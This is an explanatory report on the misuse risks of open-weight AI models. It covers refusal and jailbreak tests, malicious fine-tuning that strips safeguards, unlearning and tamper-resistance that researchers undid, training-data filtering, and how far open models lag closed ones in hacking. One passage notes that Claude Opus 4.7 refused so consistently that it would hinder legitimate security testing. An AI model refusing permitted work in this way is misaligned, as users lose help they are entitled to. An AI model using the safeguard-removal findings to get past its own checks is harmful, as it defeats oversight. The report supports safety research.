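Many people will use a model without altering it, so its original refusals still matter. The most detailed public test of these refusals in a recent open-weight model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, 30 requests for cyberattack help that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

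The model behaved differently when it had to build attacks itself. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to build a working attack. The model had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. A criminal has no reason to state a malicious purpose, and CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

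The safety nonprofit SaferAI got an even starker result in its own 2026 evaluation. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 responds mainly to stated intentions, as CAISI's results suggest. Opus 4.7's refusals would also hinder a security team using the same methods to test its own systems.

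CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but it tested the American models with their developers' external filters switched on. The comparison fairly reflects what a user would encounter, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse.

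Other evaluators report similar weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute says safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past the safeguards on Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so their comparison deserves more caution than CAISI's.

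All these tests used only prompts. CAISI tested the unaltered model, with its trained refusals in place, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Better refusals would deter casual users, but a developer that wants to know what a determined user could do has to remove the refusals and test the model without them.

### Worst-case capability

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to what it can already do. Users can extend its abilities by training it on new material, connecting it to a web browser or programming environment, or combining several copies. Its worst-case capability is the most that a skilled user could get it to do in these ways.

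A test before release can't fully measure what altering a model can achieve. Testers try a set of methods and record the best result. That result is a lower bound, because over the following years other people will try those methods and many more, including some that don't exist yet. The developer can repeat the test when a new method comes out, but it can't then tighten access to weights it has already published.

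When Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in September 2024, it could solve about 27% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition. Four months later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *s1* that they had raised the score to 57% by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 worked solutions and making it reason for longer before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips. The worked solutions came from a Google model that did not exist in September, so nobody could have run this test when Alibaba released the weights. The skill was harmless, but the same sort of training could improve a dangerous one.

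*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not execute arbitrary code on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks in a joint US and UK test in July 2026. That result covers only the methods the testers tried, so other methods might still succeed.

Sometimes an attacker can succeed just by having a model try many times. If a model builds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Repeated attempts work well for software, where the attacker can immediately see whether an exploit runs, but badly in biology, where checking a single answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

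The lower-bound argument has a limit. With enough money, somebody could turn a weak model into a strong one, but most of the danger would then come from the new training rather than the original release. This is another reason to specify the attacker's budget and skill before the test, as Zhang recommends. Even then, the estimate will leave doubt. Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Montreal institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

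### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of releasing them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialised data and plenty of computing power, then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as that attacker might. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

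First they trained the model to stop refusing. Then, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For cybersecurity, they gave it a programming environment and trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

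They compared the results with OpenAI's own closed model o3 and with open-weight models that were already available, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models that reach "High" capability, and the company had judged o3 to be below that level in both fields. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, OpenAI could infer that it was below High too.

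The altered gpt-oss-120b did worse than o3 in both fields. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on biology questions about troubleshooting and tacit laboratory knowledge (practical know-how that seldom appears in textbooks). The best models on that test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. But R1-0528 and Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, had scores similar to gpt-oss-120b's.

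Zhang summarises the study as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues were more cautious, writing that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. They said the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, which it did on 5 August 2025.

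This was a much more serious test than prompting the model as shipped. A leading laboratory did the training, so the result may overstate what most attackers could have achieved that month. OpenAI also had outside experts, including the evaluation group METR, review its methods. But it had an interest in the outcome and made the final decision itself, and the study covered only two kinds of harm. OpenAI could also have compared gpt-oss with a more dangerous model than o3, its ChatGPT agent, which it had begun treating as High in biology in July as a precaution. The o3 comparison could show that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in August 2025, but not how long it would stay there as training methods improved.

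If each developer only has to show that its model adds little to what existing open-weight models can do, small increases in capability can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on this kind of comparison. It rates Beam's offensive cyber risk as limited because the model is consistent with comparable open-weight models and shows no decisive new capability. Beam outperforms every Western open-weight model in the comparison but not the leading open-weight models overall. Its developer, Reflection, may be right that Beam adds little, but the rating depends on what other companies have already released.

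### Why larger models have more to lose

Removing safeguards from a weak model may hardly matter, because the model has few dangerous capabilities for its refusals to block. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how this effect changes with model size. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. After removing the safeguards in several ways, they measured how often the models refused and how capable they were in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The gap widened as the models got larger.

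Removing refusals makes more dangerous answers available from a more capable model. Suppose a small model can correctly answer 30% of a set of dangerous questions and a large one can answer 80%. As released, both refuse 90% of the questions, whether or not they could answer them, so users get correct answers to 3% of the questions from the small model and 8% from the large one. Without the refusals, users get 30% and 80%. Removal therefore adds 27 percentage points for the small model and 72 for the large one, even though both were equally well trained to refuse.

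A test of the models as shipped would show a difference of only five points, so a developer could easily mistake the larger model for a slightly riskier version of the smaller one. The finding does not establish that the larger model would enable an attack, since carrying out an attack is much harder than answering questions. It also comes from two model families that are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything peculiar to them. As long as larger models contain more knowledge and refusals mainly suppress answers, refusals will hide more knowledge in a stronger model.

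### Training compute as an alternative measure

Tests miss capabilities that later methods can draw out, so some people in online AI safety discussions want to judge open releases by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A related proposal is to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Both are meant to reflect how much the model learned in training, including anything nobody yet knows how to use.

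A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and the estimate does not depend on how skilful or motivated the testers are. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. The figures below use this formula for two well-known open-weight models.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
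|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the Llama model's training compute, yet it matched or beat that model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a limit that the Llama model exceeds but DeepSeek-V3 does not. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3 with comparatively little further training. Distillation from a stronger model can likewise make a model more capable without using enough compute to exceed the limit. A compute limit can also overstate risk, because it treats a model trained without dangerous biology texts the same as one trained with them.

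A limit on training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use and better prompting, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most techniques matched the gains from more than five times the original compute, and some from more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A regulator could allow for these gains by adding a safety margin. If it considered models trained with 10^26 operations dangerous, a twentyfold margin would put the limit at 5 × 10^24. That limit would cover many models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but it still wouldn't cover DeepSeek-V3.

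Compute is more useful for deciding which models need thorough testing. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use it as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and should not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. For an open-weight model above the threshold, that scrutiny could include a study like OpenAI's, with the attacker's assumed budget stated in advance and some allowance for better methods later. Small models with specialised training would need a separate trigger, because a compute threshold would miss even dangerous ones.

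## Safeguards designed to survive release

Most of the safeguards that users strip out of released models only hide abilities the models still have. A developer could instead try to release a model that never had the dangerous ability, or that has really lost it. Users would then have nothing to uncover, and the developer would not need to recall the model for that reason. This is the main technical reply to the second premise, and it has had some success in biology.

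Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data (data filtering), train a finished model to lose knowledge it has (unlearning), or train it in a way that makes later modification difficult (tamper-resistant training). The evidence is strongest for data filtering. Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are more convenient because they start from a finished model, but outside researchers have usually undone them quickly.

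### Leaving material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering training data. Researchers at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models from scratch, some with and some without text about biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of training documents, so the team used software to sort them. A language model extracted typical terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous subject, and a simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went into the training set. A small language model, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, could then check the rest and keep harmless ones, such as a leaflet telling people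 to cover their cough. Together, the two checks used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, the team skipped the second check and discarded everything the word list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. For a milder version, the team applied the second check to this smaller set and removed only 5.0% of it.

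The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess without reading them. It also added a harder version in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal calculations when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtering did not noticeably reduce reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

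The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in about 10,000 steps. (In each step, the training software adjusts the model's weights once, using a batch of text.) O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

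The results do not support the claim by Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, in a University of Oxford press statement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The models learned something from the retraining, even though it used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. They were also weak, because the team trained them just long enough for the unfiltered one to get half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Scoring high on that test takes far less ability than helping to make a weapon, so the study could not show directly whether filtering prevents such help.

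Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers also found one version of filtering ineffective when they tested gpt-oss, a much stronger model. The cause is hard to establish because developers seldom publish how much data they filtered out or how they chose what to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to confuse the model. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and the model's test scores sometimes went up.

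### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that a developer has already trained. In a widely used method called RMU, the developer collects texts on the dangerous subject and harmless texts. Further training pushes the model's internal calculations towards a random pattern when it processes the dangerous texts, while leaving them unchanged for the harmless ones. If this works, the model answers questions on the dangerous subject almost at random but can still do everything else.

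A model that scores low after unlearning may still hold the knowledge. In a 2024 experiment described in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and then asked about the others. The models recovered more than 88% of the knowledge. Relearning some facts should not have restored the others if they were gone, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

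Unlearning can fail with even less effort. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. The study concluded that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mainly hide knowledge.

### Training a model to resist modification

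In tamper-resistant training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to misbehave and records how the weights changed. It then adjusts the original so that the same change would do less damage, and repeats both steps many times. The aim is for the model to keep refusing harmful requests after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

Researchers who propose such methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers try to break them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, one of the best-known methods, because earlier tests had found that it failed under fine-tuning and made the model worse.

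One reason for the gap is that the inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test it against. A defence may stop fine-tuning at one speed and fail at another, and a real attacker can try both. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. They rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a full and convincing one). Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. The test covers refusals, so its results don't apply to models that lack the harmful knowledge.

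*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, makes the strongest recent claim for this approach. Their method, PATCHER, trains the model against much longer simulated attacks. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded after malicious fine-tuning from 56% to 18%, but when the attacker used a different set of training examples, the share fell only from 76% to 71%. An attacker can choose the examples, so the second result is the better guide to what PATCHER would achieve after release. In the same comparison, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training.

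### Finer filters and removable parts

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text and misses dangerous passages inside harmless documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, so a news report about a war could stay in the training set without its two sentences on a disease. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion weights is very small by current standards.

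Filtering out medical tokens did not make the models harder to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more harmless requests. Document filtering worked badly, because the document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some of a small model's weights for biology. Texts labelled as biology updated only those weights, and the researchers set them to zero after training. Labelling mistakes do less harm than they do with filtering, because unlabelled biology texts also tend to change mainly the reserved weights. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach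 the same level of general knowledge.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in a model with 800 million weights. They wanted to let developers give different users different abilities. For example, a vetted vaccine laboratory could have the virology part while the public got the model without it.

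These methods require training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues reported in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* a way to do something similar with a finished model. Their method works on models that are divided into experts, such as Kimi K3. They first copied the experts whose use increased most when the model read dangerous text instead of ordinary text. They then trained the copies on dangerous text and the original experts on harmless text, so that the originals gradually lost the dangerous knowledge. Finally, they removed the copies and used RMU to clean up what was left of that knowledge.

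On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, this reduced the WMDP-Bio score from 83% to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82% to 77%, with more than half of the loss in biology and health. After further training on 250 million tokens of harmless material, the WMDP-Bio score rose only to 43%. A version treated with RMU alone went from 44% back up to 78%.

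This is the best result of 2026 for removing knowledge from a finished model, but it doesn't show that the released version would resist an attacker. The researchers did the further training with the removable experts still attached. Those experts absorbed much of what the model relearned, and the researchers then removed them. Somebody who downloaded the public version wouldn't have those experts, and would have no reason to remove them even if they did. The test does show that a developer can continue ordinary training without bringing back all the dangerous knowledge, though this worked less well on another model, Intern-S2, whose score rose from 30% to 55%. The developer would also have to guard the removed experts as carefully as the weights of a closed model, since putting them back into Qwen3.5 raised its score to 81%.

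### Measuring durability

Claims about durability are hard to compare unless researchers agree on what counts as undoing a safeguard. A simple measure starts with the share of the lost score that retraining restores:

recovered share = (score after retraining − score as released) ÷ (score without the safeguard − score as released)

A safeguard's durability is the smallest amount of resources any tested method needs to restore, say, 90% of the lost score without ruining the model's general ability. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, the share of the lost score recovered was (78.3 − 44.1) ÷ (83.2 − 44.1), or 87%, for RMU and 20% for the removable experts, though the second figure comes from the developer's own training, not an attack.

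Training steps are a poor unit of cost, because one step may process a few thousand tokens or several million. Tokens are better. Shilov and colleagues report that an attacker needed 13 million tokens of biology text to bring their RMU model back to the level of an unprotected one, 85 to 92 million for filtered models, and 92 million for the model with removable weights. Other studies find quite different advantages for filtering:

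| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Retraining that filtering withstood, compared with a safeguard added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Weapons-related biology | More than 10 times as much |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights | Biology | About 7 times as much |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | 1.5 times as much for documents, 13 times for tokens |

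All three favour filtering, but the result for documents in the last row suggests that "ten times" is not a general rule. The studies used different subjects, filters and definitions of success.

Money is the most useful measure of how hard a safeguard is to remove, because a developer deciding on a release can compare it with an attacker's budget. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at $4 per chip per hour. Retraining Kimi K3 on the same number of tokens would take about 15 times as much arithmetic and perhaps cost a few thousand dollars, allowing for the difficulty of training such a large model. Somebody willing to pay for 10,000 steps of retraining could probably pay for 50,000.

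The training data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. The expense and difficulty would stop many individuals, but not a state with its own biologists. As with removing refusals, one person who pays can share the retrained model with everyone else.

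As with tests of worst-case capability, an attacker may later find a better method than the researchers did. In *Deep Ignorance*, the retraining ended before the filtered models had caught up, so the study doesn't establish how much more retraining they would have needed.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

A model can also use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. But no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and access to the summaries.

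O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. This is a fair reply for a single fact in a single summary, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain why an experiment failed. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find technical answers online better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search engine, but they know of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering probably helps most with knowledge that is hard to find or that nobody has written down clearly.

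### Why hacking is harder to filter than virology

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge is in texts that a developer can recognise and do without, as with much of virology. A model doesn't need information about how a virus became more transmissible to write software or summarise contracts, and it is unlikely to work this out from unrelated text. A developer can also accept losing some harmless biology to be safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Removing toxic text, for example, has sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers, perhaps because they were trained on too little of it to recognise it.

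Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. To fix a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how the flaw works, which is also most of what it needs to know to exploit it. A developer could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but not lessons on how computers manage memory or the millions of public bug reports that make a model good at repairing code. A model that programs well might rediscover many of the missing techniques by trial and error. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills.

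Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's score on the cybersecurity version of WMDP from 58% to 28%, with little effect on its general scores. But that test is multiple-choice, and their general tests did not include writing code. The result therefore does not show whether the model could still find and exploit a flaw in real software, or whether it had become a worse programmer.

### Whether developers will filter

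Developers have to filter training data before the most expensive stage of training. If the filter removes too little, the developer may not find out until the model is finished, and might then have to retrain it. If it removes too much, the model will be less useful to doctors, vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to ask about diseases. A company competing on test scores therefore has some reason not to filter, especially if its rivals don't.

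The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts controlling the training data and giving auditors full access to a model among the most important ways to manage the risks of open weights. The institute helped to run *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not a neutral judge of filtering. It says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filters for some harmful content, but the public doesn't know how those filters work or how effective they are. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

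Even a perfect filter would protect only the model it was used on. Somebody who wants help with virology can use an unfiltered open-weight model instead, including one already released. Filtering would therefore do the most good if the developers of all the leading open-weight models adopted it before their models became capable enough to give dangerous help.

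## How quickly capabilities reach open-weight models

The time left to filter open-weight models' training data depends partly on how far those models lag behind closed ones. The third premise of the argument for restriction is that this lag is short. Most recent measurements put it between two and seven months, depending on the subject, the model and how catching up is defined.

### Calculating the lag

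To calculate a lag, researchers give open and closed models the same tests, take the open model's score and look for the first closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = date the open weights appeared − date a closed model first reached that score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used to compare models from different years. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, because nobody published a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Raschka's figures for five well-known releases show no steady trend:

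| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

A lag of this kind measures how long open-weight models take to reach a level that closed models have already passed, and the current frontier may be well above that level. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a similar index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that score, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was by then at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

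The estimated lag between closed and open-weight models can change by months depending on what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model and estimates the uncertainty in each score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. When Epoch instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

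Epoch thinks its method may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, shared in online AI safety discussions, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to well-known benchmarks at the expense of its wider abilities. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but his suspicion fits Epoch's observation. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private, so they may have reached a given score earlier than the public record suggests.

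The lag also depends on the subject tested, so mathematics scores alone can suggest that there is none. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 74%.

These figures all concern the largest models, which need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

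### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed public measurement for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and compared them with earlier closed models.

One part of the study tested models on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, working out what a compiled program does, and cryptography. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 8 as requiring an expert with more than ten years of it, and the rest as somewhere in between. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,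 both from February, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, from April, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months and V4-Pro by about five.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

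AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro's lag on the network must have been more than seven months. Signal and Syntax reported in May that CAISI had put V4-Pro about eight months behind across several subjects. In internal tests, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the best open models got closer.

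They were also much cheaper to use at the developers' advertised prices:

| Open model | Closed model with similar results on narrow tasks | Cost per task that both always solved | Cost of one full network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 | $46 against about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 | $1.19 against about $85 |

An attacker could make about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed partly by chance, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

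AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks, because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns against applying the results to other subjects, so the study doesn't show how far open models lag in biology.

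### Kimi K3 and the jump in the frontier

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, too late for that study. AISI and CAISI tested it together while it was still only a hosted service, and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 didn't reach the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

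K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had managed six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, and K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability. K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few tests of that model.

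K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but it was far below the frontier in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber tests, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

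A single lag figure can mislead after a sudden jump in closed-model performance. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, 52 in March and 80 in April. An open model that scores 53 in July is counted as three months behind, because the first closed model to score at least 53 appeared in April. But the open model is 27 points below that closed model, and the three-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach 80.

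This happened with K3. In AISI's spring tests on The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. K3 averaged 17, barely better than Opus 4.6, which came out almost six months before K3's weights. Yet the formula pairs K3 with Mythos Preview, the first of these models to get past step 17, and gives a lag of less than four months. AISI had warned in July that its own figure did not predict whether open models would reproduce the spring's advances.

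The same lag means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag between open and closed models at about 4.4 months, using METR data on the length of tasks that models can complete 50% of the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their task length doubled every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings (log₂ 1.74 ≈ 0.8), which take about 4.4 months at that rate. If closed models' task length doubled every three months instead, a 4.4-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as open ones could.

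### Measurements since August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that, like Mythos Preview, it was good at building complete attacks without human help. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months before, which suggests that Epoch counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August. If so, the lag at release was about four to five months.

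The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones, and K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was just under five months. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

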